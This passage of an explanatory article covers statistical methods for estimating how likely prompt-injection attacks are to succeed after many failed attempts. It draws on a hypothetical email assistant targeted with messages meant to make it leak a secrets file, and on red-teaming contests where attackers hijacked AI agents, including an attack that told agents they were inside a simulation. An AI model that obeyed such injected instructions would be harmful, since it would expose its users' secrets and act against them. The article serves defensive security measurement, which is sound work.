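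The same paper warns that using upper limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, an owner might compare an old filter that let through ten of 1,000 test attacks with a new filter that stopped all of 100. The new filter's upper limit is 3%, so an owner who compared that limit with the old filter's observed 1% would keep the old one. With a uniform prior, the expected rate is about 1% for each filter, so the owner could reasonably choose on price.

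### Kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet

So far we have treated all failures alike, but their variety helps predict whether the next attack will be of a new kind. If most of the emails to Fiu were the only one of their kind, the next would probably be new too, but if nearly all were fake audits and fake emergencies, we could expect another of those.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate this. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects the method with their work on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among *n* observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

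*f*₁ / *n*

This is because taking out one observation eliminates its kind from the collection only if no other observation is of that kind. So *f*₁ of the *n* observations would each have been of a new kind if they had come last. If 120 of Fiu's 6,000 emails were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next email is of a new kind would be about 2%.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks whether any expose an error. Ecologists face a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, a "species" can be the path an input takes through the code. If no input has caused an error so far, an error would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes an error, called the residual risk, can't exceed the chance that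 it reveals a new species.

For Fiu, this limit would be 2%, much looser than the 0.05% from the rule of three. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue a test. When it is close to zero, another thousand emails from the same crowd would mostly repeat old tricks, so the organiser would do better to find different people.

If we count each of the 92,615 LLMail-Inject prompts outside the 198 groups as its own kind, we would estimate that about 45% of further unique prompts would be of a new kind. Some of those would surely be old ideas in new wording, but the estimate suggests that the participants had not run out of new ideas after 208,095 prompts.

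*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that methods from ecology can work for software flaws. A biologist can catch fish from a lake twice and use the number caught both times to estimate how many live there. But when a fuzzer crashes a program twice, it is often unclear whether the same flaw caused both crashes, and the crashes may not be independent. Both objections also apply to Good-Turing estimates. Telling kinds apart seems an especially serious problem for prompt injection, where reasonable people could sort the same emails into 12 kinds or 500.

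Researchers have made some progress with dependence. A Good-Turing estimate that counts each piece of code separately goes wrong because a single input can run many pieces for the first time. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input reaches a new part of a program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on eight real programs, their method's median error was about a fifth of the standard method's. Someone sorting attack emails could do the same, since one email often combines several tricks.

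### When the search learns from its failures

A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without learning from earlier ones. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and builds more inputs from them, so its chance of finding a particular error rises as it runs. An estimate of that chance based on its past failures will tend to be too low.

In *STADS*, Böhme ran a greybox fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found reasonably small errors in the estimates. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later concluded, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

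Böhme and colleagues proposed corrections, which Lee and Böhme later tested in 24-hour greybox campaigns. One correction underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Lee and Böhme's own version overestimated it, which is the safer error, by a factor of about 30 on average. We should therefore be wary of precise figures for attackers who learn, even when specialists calculate them.

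Fiu's contest was closer to blackbox fuzzing, because most senders got no reply. LLMail-Inject gave teams feedback on every submission and didn't penalise failures. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier failed 89 times on average before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as a judge failed 506 times. The number of failures varied enormously between teams, but a log of only their first three emails would probably have made both defences look much stronger than they were.

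### The same distribution

All these calculations assume that future attempts come from the same distribution as past ones. The attackers, their effort and the system they attack must stay roughly the same, or change only in ways that don't affect the chance of success.

This assumption failed during the contest, when Fiu began treating emails as suspicious after reading hundreds of attacks. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary by chance from tests whose results depend on what happened before. Statistics can handle chance variation fairly easily. For tests that depend on earlier ones, Böhme recommends restoring the system to exactly the same state each time. Irarrázaval did part of this by switching to a fresh context for each email, so the rule of three suits the emails after the switch better than those before it. If there were 2,000 of them,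 the upper limit on the success rate per email would be 0.15%.

Attackers can also change. Böhme writes that an estimate of residual risk applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. It also covers only flaws the fuzzer could have reached. If an app fails when the battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, however long it runs. Similarly, 6,000 emails provide no evidence about an attack hidden in a web page the assistant reads.

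The formulas don't account for such a change. An email perfected on a private copy of Fiu would be email number 6,001, and under the uniform prior its estimated chance of success would still be one in 6,002.

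## Estimate how skill is spread among those who tried

The calculations so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whether it is an expert's polished email or a joke from someone who quit a minute later. This assumption matters little if people are about equally skilled. But if a few are far better than the rest, the average success rate is a poor guide to how often those few would succeed, and they are the people the owner should worry about.

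### Two crowds with the same average

Imagine a contest that 1,000 people might enter. In an even crowd, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so if all of them enter, they all fail with probability

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

In a lopsided crowd of 1,000 people, one expert is sure to win and nobody else can, so the average chance of winning is still 0.1%. But if the expert enters only one contest in ten, nobody wins in 90% of contests.

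A contest without a winner is therefore more than twice as likely with the lopsided crowd. If we thought the two crowds equally likely beforehand, the failed contest should raise our confidence in the lopsided one from 50% to 71%. That is worse for the owner, because the lopsided crowd includes someone who can break the system at will. A thief who hires one of the 1,000 people at random has a 0.1% chance of success with either crowd. A thief who can find and hire the best person has the same 0.1% chance with the even crowd, but will certainly succeed with the lopsided one.

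*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a simple measure of such differences, for comparing variants of a jailbreak:

(best rate − average rate) / best rate

If we apply it to people instead, the even crowd scores 0 and the lopsided one scores 0.999. The score would be undefined for Fiu's contestants, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

### A model of personal success rates

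Most real crowds are somewhere between these extremes. The beta-binomial model describes them with two numbers, *α* and *β*. It assumes that each person has a fixed chance *p* of success per attempt, and that *p* varies between people according to a beta distribution with average *α*/(*α* + *β*). For a given average, smaller values of *α* and *β* mean larger differences between people. The chance that a randomly chosen person has *k* successes in *n* attempts is

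C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + *α*, *n* − *k* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and B is the beta function, which any statistics program can calculate. For *k* = 0 the formula becomes a product with one factor per attempt:

*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *n* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *n* − 1)

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before, because someone who has already failed many times is probably one of the less skilled.

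The table compares three crowds in which the average attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time.

| Crowd | Chance that a random person succeeds within 1,000 attempts | Share of people with a better than 10% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 63% | None |
| Mild differences (*α* = 1, *β* = 999) | 50% | Practically none |
| Large differences (*α* = 0.01, *β* = 9.99) | 5% | 0.2% |

If skill varies widely, persistence helps most people very little because their chance per attempt is almost zero. But about two people in every 1,000 would probably succeed within a few dozen attempts.

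To fit the model, we choose the *α* and *β* that make everyone's observed successes and failures most likely, even if people made different numbers of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with harmful requests instead of people, since some requests are much easier to get past a language model than others. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one kind of attack was less successful than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so the ranking of attacks can depend on how many times the attacker tries.

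The model fits Fiu's contestants fairly well in one respect. They got almost no feedback, so their chances probably stayed about the same from one email to the next. It would fit LLMail-Inject's teams less well, because they could learn from every failure.

### Why failures alone can't show the spread

The method works only if some attempts succeed. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) illustrates the general problem using coins that may each have a different bias. Suppose we flip every coin twice. If a quarter of them land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and the rest land one of each, the coins are probably all fair. If half land heads twice and the other half land tails twice, there are probably two kinds of coin, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Half of all flips are heads in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by flipping each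 coin more than once.

To estimate the variance of attackers' success rates, we would take the share of attackers who succeed twice in two attempts and subtract the square of the average success rate. Nobody in Fiu's log succeeded even once, so both figures are zero.

Two very different crowds could easily have produced that log:

- Every email has a 1 in 8,700 chance of working, whoever sends it.
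- One person in 2,900 succeeds with every email, and nobody else ever does.

In either case, there is about a 50% chance that 2,000 people sending three emails each would all fail. But the cases differ for a determined attacker who sends 1,000 emails. In the first, anyone who does this has an 11% chance of succeeding. In the second, the extra emails are useless to most people, and the rare expert needs only one. Fitting a beta-binomial model doesn't help us choose between the cases, because when every attempt has failed, the best fit is always that nobody can succeed.

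More contestants wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that when each person makes only *t* attempts, the expected error in the estimated spread exceeds 1/(4*t*) in the worst case, however many people take part. The error is the average distance we would have to move people's estimated success rates to match the true distribution. With three attempts each, the worst-case expected error is more than eight percentage points.

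Fiu's log isn't the worst case, because so many failures show that nearly everyone's success rate is low. But the strongest attackers barely affect this kind of average. Among 2,900 people, one who is certain to succeed shifts it by about 0.03 percentage points, so an estimate could be excellent by this standard and still miss that person.

### Scoring partial progress

An organiser can learn more from failures by recording how far each attempt got, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did in LLMail-Inject. A team that often gets past the detectors is closer to success than one that never does, even if neither has won.

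Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can overestimate how often an attack passes them all. In the contest's first phase, 49% of retrieved emails escaped the detectors, and 6.7% would have worked without any detectors. Multiplying these gives 3.3%, about four times the 0.8% that actually succeeded, because the detectors tended to catch the same emails that persuaded the model.

The error could also go the other way. If the same few people are good at every stage, multiplying the crowd's averages will underestimate how often those people succeed, so it is better to keep each person's results together.

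For Fiu, the stages could have been reading the whole email, accepting the request as legitimate, opening secrets.env, drafting a reply that contained the secret, and sending it. Irrarázaval's remark that some approaches "got closer" suggests he noticed some differences of this kind. A record of how far each sender got would have shown whether the same few people kept getting further than the rest. But partial progress can mislead if the last stage is much harder than the others, because a person may be very good at getting an email read and bad at everything after that.

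### Giving the same crowd weaker targets

Another remedy is to let the same people attack several systems, some of which they can break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included an assistant reading email, a programming agent working on shared code, and an agent operating a web page. They had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants wouldn't choose targets by reputation.

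Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, but Opus in only 13. The other 24 scenarios alone would have looked like Fiu's contest, with many attempts on Opus and no successes. The same crowd broke every other model in at least one scenario, and some models in every scenario, so we know that these failures didn't come from an unskilled crowd.

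An item-response model can use such results to separate the skill of the attackers from the difficulty of the targets. Psychologists developed these models for exams, where a pupil's score depends on both ability and how hard the questions are. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, an attacker with skill *θ* breaks a target of difficulty *δ* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

If skill and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

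By this formula, the Arena's overall success rates put Opus roughly 2.9 units above Gemini, though different people may have attacked the two. Suppose one person succeeds in half of their attempts on Gemini and another in 1%. We would expect their success rates on Opus to be about 5% and 0.05%. If each sent Opus three emails, both would probably fail and look equally unskilled. With 100 emails each, the better attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the other would have a 5% chance. A few attempts on Gemini would be enough to tell them apart.

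The Elo system, familiar from chess, uses the same idea with a different scale. If the attacker's rating is *S* and the target's is *D*, then

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *S*)/400))

On this scale, Opus would be about 500 points above Gemini. After each attempt, the attacker's rating changes by *K* × (result − *P*), where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. The target's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Updating after each attempt is convenient when people join and leave throughout a contest. But if everybody fails, the target's rating keeps rising with each attempt. The weaker targets help us estimate the crowd's skill, but we still get only a lower limit on the difficulty of an unbroken target.

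The weaker targets should be neither trivial nor nearly impossible for the people being tested. In the Rasch model, the information an attempt gives about skill is proportional to *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success, so it is largest when *P* is 50%. One attempt with a 50% chance gives about as much information as 2,500 attempts with a 0.01% chance. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the Rasch model to safety tests of language models and, for the same reason, looks for test items that a given language model passes about half the time.

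### Attacks transfer down more easily than up

Under the Rasch model, one number describes each attacker's skill, whatever the target, so someone who does well against weak models should have a better than average chance against a strong one. We can test a similar idea about the attacks themselves using data from Dziemian and colleagues, who took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one again on all the models that could handle it.

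The 44 attacks in this collection that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus, although they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports that attacks that broke robust models transferred to weaker ones but not the other way round.

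All 276 attempts to use attacks that had worked on Qwen failed against Opus, but the true success rate may not be zero. Ordinary attempts on Opus succeeded 0.5% of the time, and at that rate 276 independent attempts would all fail about a quarter of the time. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1%. Having worked on Qwen therefore gave an attack little or no visible advantage against Opus.

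Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more informative. Sonnet was the second most robust model by transfer results, and attacks on it succeeded 1.0% of the time in the contest. Attacks that had broken it worked on Opus more than 10% of the time, over 20 times the rate for ordinary attempts. Similar weaknesses in the two Anthropic models may be only part of the explanation, because attacks on Anthropic's less robust Haiku 4.5 worked on Opus less than 10% of the time. A calibration target should probably be only somewhat weaker than the real one.

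These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers ran each attack only once per model, and an attack often failed when they repeated it on a model it had already broken. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. The 44 attacks on Opus are also a small sample, especially if some are versions of the same idea.

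Irarrázaval could still use this method by sending the 6,000 saved emails to copies of Fiu that run on weaker models. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a similar test after their contest, and the attacks they had collected worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini. If several of Fiu's senders broke a model slightly less robust than Opus 4.6, we would know that the contest had attracted some relevant skill. If nobody broke even a weak model, the 6,000 failures would be better evidence that the senders lacked skill than that Opus is robust. This test would probably underestimate the senders' skill, because they wrote for Fiu and never saw how the weaker copies responded.

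### A few people account for most successes

Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active of the Arena's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, and about the same share of submissions for judging and of successes. On average, each person in the top 50 made roughly 4,800 attempts and had 150 successes, compared with roughly 80 attempts and two or three successes for each of the others.

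If the same 50 people lead in both attempts and successes, their success rate per attempt is about the same as everyone else's, so they may have succeeded more often because they tried 60 times as often, not because they are more skilled. But they may also have spent more of their attempts on the hardest targets, in which case they are more skilled than the equal rates suggest. Separating these explanations would require a model that includes both the person and the target, and each participant's results.

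The attacks people invented are better evidence of unequal skill. Dziemian and colleagues looked for universal attacks, meaning groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The most widely effective group told the agent that it was inside a simulation. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single user contributed all 63 of its attacks. Three other users each contributed one of the next three groups by number of scenarios, and the fifth came from nine people.

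Without that one user, the organisers might never have seen the contest's most versatile attack. This is a milder case of the lopsided crowd. However, anyone who finds a working trick will try it in many scenarios with small changes, so the method for finding universal attacks tends to pick out groups of attacks by one author. Someone else might also have found the same trick a week later.

The Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena, ran in March and April 2025, provides some results for individuals. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 succeeded. The average participant therefore had about 31 successes. The ranking published by Gray Swan (2025) counts unique breaks, which appear to be distinct combinations of model and scenario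 that a person has broken:

| Rank | Unique breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 924 each |
| 6 | 910 |
| 7 | 899 |
| 8 | 848 |
| 9 | 843 |
| 10 | 835 |

These ten people, about 0.5% of the participants, account for at least 14% of all successes. The top five tied at 924, which is 44 × 21, probably because they broke all 44 scenarios on 21 models and had nothing left to break. The challenge was therefore too easy to show how good they were, much as Fiu's contest was too hard to show how good anyone was. We can't tell from the ranking whether any of the five is slightly better than the sixth-placed contestant or ten times better.

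We could not have learned any of this from the overall success rates. Attempts on the most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, succeeded only 1.5% of the time, yet contestants eventually broke it in every scenario. The best contestant is also not a reliable guide to the best possible attacker, since *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker has substantially outperformed human attackers on the Arena's scenarios.

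Bug bounties, in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws, have been running for longer and give us more data on individuals. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a large bounty platform. Among the more productive researchers, the share who found more than *x* bugs in a programme was roughly proportional to

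*x*^(−1.63)

By this formula, researchers who find more than 100 bugs are about 43 times rarer than those who find more than ten. Even so, no single researcher found most of the bugs in a programme. Twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings different skills and finds bugs that others miss, and they advise organisers to recruit new people instead of trying to keep the most successful ones.

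That advice seems sensible for a contest like Fiu's, where one unusual idea is enough. But the data don't fully establish the reasoning behind it. Large programmes may attract more researchers because their software has more bugs to find, which would produce the same pattern.

Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, take nearly the opposite view of recruitment, expecting that more people would add little to the total number of flaws reported. They studied Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform where 703 people reported nearly 160,000 website flaws of one common type. One person reported over 23,000, while half reported ten or fewer and 19% reported only one. The difference may come from the kind of work. Finding this type of flaw is easy to automate, so somebody with a good scanning program can report thousands across the web, whereas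 the HackerOne figures count what each person found in one organisation's systems.

The number of flaws somebody reports therefore reflects their tools and spare time as well as their skill. It is also uncertain how quickly people become rarer at the highest levels of output. Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal curve fitted their data slightly better than a power law, which Maillart and colleagues used. The two curves can be hard to tell apart over most of the range. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.63, people with ten times the output are always about 43 times rarer. Under a log-normal curve, that factor grows with each further tenfold increase, so people far better than anyone in the data are much less likely to exist.

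## Extrapolate from the observed tail

Even if we could measure every contestant's skill, it would be hard to predict how much better the best of 2,000,000 people would be than the best of 2,000. The answer depends on the top of the skill range, where a contest provides the least data.

Suppose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. One person in 2,000 is more than 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and one in 2,000,000 is more than 4.9. Making a crowd a thousand times as large therefore raises the skill of its best member by only 1.6 standard deviations.

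If skill follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the share of people with a skill above *x* is proportional to 1/*x*². The level that one person in *n* exceeds is then proportional to √*n*, so making the crowd 1,000 times larger multiplies that level by √1,000, or about 32.

Even if skill is normally distributed, the strongest attackers can be more dangerous than the extra 1.6 standard deviations suggest, because one standard deviation of skill may change the odds of success a little or a lot. In the Rasch model, each unit of skill multiplies those odds by *e*. The extra 1.6 standard deviations therefore multiply the odds of breaking a given target by about 5 if one standard deviation equals one unit, and by about 120 if it equals three.

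### Three types of tail

Extreme value theory is the part of statistics that deals with rare, extreme values. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall when they have a few decades of wave measurements and want protection from a wave that comes once in several centuries.

Its central theorem is about the largest of *n* independent draws from one distribution. The maximum tends to grow with *n*, so we shift and rescale it to make different values of *n* comparable. If its distribution then settles into a fixed form, that form must belong to one of three families. After rescaling, the chance that the maximum is below *x* is:

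- Gumbel: exp(−*e*^(−*x*)). This is the usual result when high values become rare quickly but have no fixed limit, as with normal, exponential and log-normal distributions.
- Fréchet: exp(−*x*^(−*c*)) for positive *x*. This is the result for power laws such as the Pareto distribution.
- Reverse Weibull: exp(−(−*x*)^*c*) for negative *x*. This family has an upper limit, which the rescaling puts at zero.

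Looking only at the maximum wastes most of the data, so statisticians often use every value above a high threshold *u*. A related theorem gives the approximate chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than *y*:

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, where *σ* sets the scale and the shape parameter *ξ* determines the type of tail. If *ξ* is negative, the chance reaches zero at *y* = *σ*/|*ξ*|, so nobody can score above *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|. If *ξ* is zero, the chance is *e*^(−*y*/*σ*), which falls quickly but never reaches zero. If *ξ* is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/*ξ*, so a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has *ξ* = 0.5.

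For example, suppose 20 of 2,000 contestants score above 70 points on a test of skill, and *σ* is 5. The table shows the scores that the best people would exceed for three values of *ξ*.

| Shape *ξ* | Score that 1 in 2,000 exceeds | Score that 1 in 2,000,000 exceeds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 81 | 88 | 90 |
| 0 | 85 | 120 | None |
| 0.5 | 105 | 1,474 | None |

The scores differ moderately at the edge of the data and enormously beyond it, and twenty people are too few to determine which row is right. The standard estimate of *ξ* from *k* values has a standard error of about (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*, or 0.22 for 20 values if the true *ξ* is zero. An estimate anywhere from −0.44 to 0.44 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 400 people above the threshold, which means 40,000 contestants if the threshold stays at the top 1%. Lowering the threshold would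 provide more data, but from people whose scores may tell us little about the best contestants.

The tail's shape also depends on how we measure skill. The logarithm of a Pareto variable follows an exponential distribution, so taking logarithms changes *ξ* from 0.5 to zero without changing anybody's ability. We should therefore choose the scale before arguing about the type of tail.

### Athletics records

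Sprinting suits these methods well because the sport times every performance and keeps the results. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), the econometricians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus studied 28 athletics events to assess how good each world record was and to estimate the best possible result with the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. They used only the top performances, whereas most earlier attempts had projected the history of records into the future.

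Tilburg University estimated in a press release that the fastest a man could run the 100 metres was 9.29 seconds. The fastest of the 970 men in the version of the study published in 2008 had run it in 9.78. Usain Bolt ran 9.58 a year later, much faster than anyone in the data but still much slower than the estimated limit.

Einmahl and He (2025) revisited the question in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, using 25,244 times from 5,618 men, with up to five annual bests for each. They converted the times to speeds and estimated *ξ* from the fastest 5%, getting about −0.20, which implies a finite limit. They estimated that limit at 9.56 seconds, 0.02 below Bolt's record, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49.

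For women, *ξ* was about −0.17 and the estimated limit was 10.34 seconds. Florence Griffith Joyner's record of 10.49 seconds provides a small independent check, because she set it in 1988, before the data begin. It is faster than any woman's time in the data but slower than the estimated limit. The men's estimate has no such check because the men's data include Bolt's record.

Even with timed results from thousands of athletes, more data and a better method changed the estimated limit for men by 0.27 seconds. Einmahl and He also had to account for differences between athletes, because one athlete's times aren't draws from a pool common to all of them. When one of a man's times was among the fastest 1,000, on average 63% of his other times were too. If all the men had been equally fast, the figure would have been about 4%. Accounting for these differences reduced the variance of the estimate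 by about 35%.

An organiser who wants to do the same for attackers can't measure their strength directly. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026), a study of men's tennis, points out that research on extremes in sport has mostly covered events with direct measurements, whereas a tennis player's strength has to be inferred from wins and losses. Attackers are more like tennis players in this respect, and in Fiu's contest every attack failed.

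The best attack so far is also an unreliable measure of a defence, because it partly depends on who happened to attack. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of points systems in swimming and weightlifting that compare each performance with world records, which are themselves random extremes.

The sprinting estimates apply only to people running under today's rules. A motorcyclist would easily beat those runners, and an attacker may likewise be free to use methods that the public attempts didn't allow.

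### Measure how close a failed input came

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get a continuous measurement from failed attacks. Because a model's output varies from run to run, each input has an elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that it produces the unwanted output on any given run. Two emails that each failed once might have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion, and that difference is useful for forecasting.

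The method starts with a sample of inputs and an estimate of *p* for each. It then converts every *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Next, we rank the inputs by score and note what share of them lies above each one. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, then at the high end

ln(share of inputs scoring above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

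where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score that one input in *n* exceeds, they set the share to 1/*n*, which gives

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

and then convert this score back to a probability with *p* = *e*^(−*e*^(−*ψ*)).

Suppose the top 1 in 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.0001. The table uses only these two points, so the line passes through both.

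| Position among inputs | Elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Score *ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

The score rises by about 0.41 with every tenfold increase in the number of inputs, which is the same as multiplying −ln *p* by two thirds. Extrapolating the score this way keeps *p* below 1. If *p* instead kept rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase, the top 1 in 100,000 inputs would succeed every time, and the top 1 in 1,000,000 would have an impossible probability of 100.

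The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1 in 1,000 had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast at 1 in 100,000 would rise from 0.017 to about 0.18. Using ten points therefore helps, although ten is still few and they all come from one sample.

The simplest use of the forecasts is to estimate the success rate of the best input among *n*. An owner can also estimate how often an input's success rate will exceed some threshold, such as 50%, or the chance that at least one of *n* inputs succeeds when each runs once. That last chance can be high even if no single input is likely to succeed.

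Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel tail with an analogy to training. When developers train a language model for longer, its average −ln *p* on test text falls roughly as a power of the effort. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more inputs and keeping the best is also a kind of effort, so −ln *p* for the best input may fall in the same way. They offer this as intuition, and the evidence for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

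Assuming that the straight line keeps rising also means that the method predicts a success probability near 1 if we draw enough inputs. In the example, it predicts that the best of a billion inputs would succeed about 45% of the time. If some defence kept every input of this kind below 5%, we could not detect that limit from a line fitted to ten low scores.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fine-tuned to help with anything, write 100,000 questions meant to draw out information about it. They removed questions that contained the key word of the answer, then calculated the probability that a model would respond to each remaining question with one particular sentence. This takes much less compute than generating thousands of responses.

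They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each small set, which assumes that −ln *p* is log-normal.

Forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This difference matters most to an owner, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

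The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the log-normal fit. Assuming the average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, however, because any one exact sentence is a very unlikely response.

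For forecasts about 10,000 questions, increasing the small set from 100 to 1,000 questions reduced the average error of tail extrapolation from 2.15 to 1.29 powers of ten, while the log-normal fit barely improved. With only 100 questions, the log-normal fit was slightly better. This makes sense, since the ten highest scores are then a tenth of the set, which is too large a share to count as a tail.

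Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected 100 responses to each question, or 500 where successes were rare, and counted those that contained the key word. The average error for the worst question fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best question would succeed more than half the time. This is encouraging, but a response can contain a key word without being useful.

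The method can also help testers decide how to spend their money. In 223 comparisons between buying many attacks from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time. Always choosing the type of model that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When one option was more than 100 times better, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

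All these tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the small and large sets came from the same source. The questions were also not adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries, and leave this to later work.

Irarrázaval could apply the method to Fiu by running each saved email many times. Testing all 6,000 emails 1,000 times each would take six million runs, and by the rule of three, an email that never worked could still have a success rate of up to 0.3%. Only the ten best emails affect the fit, so he could save money by stopping early on those unlikely to be among them. He would get a forecast for a larger crowd that writes the same sort of emails and gets no replies.

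### Rare outputs and small changes of wording

Estimating *p* takes the most effort in this work. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured it by brute force. They gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests and collected 10,000 responses to each.

When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to about 18%. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but with more after 1,000 responses to each request.

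To avoid such huge samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more readily, and then draw *k* responses from that version. The estimate is

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful responses, of *P*(response | original model) / *P*(response | unsafe version)

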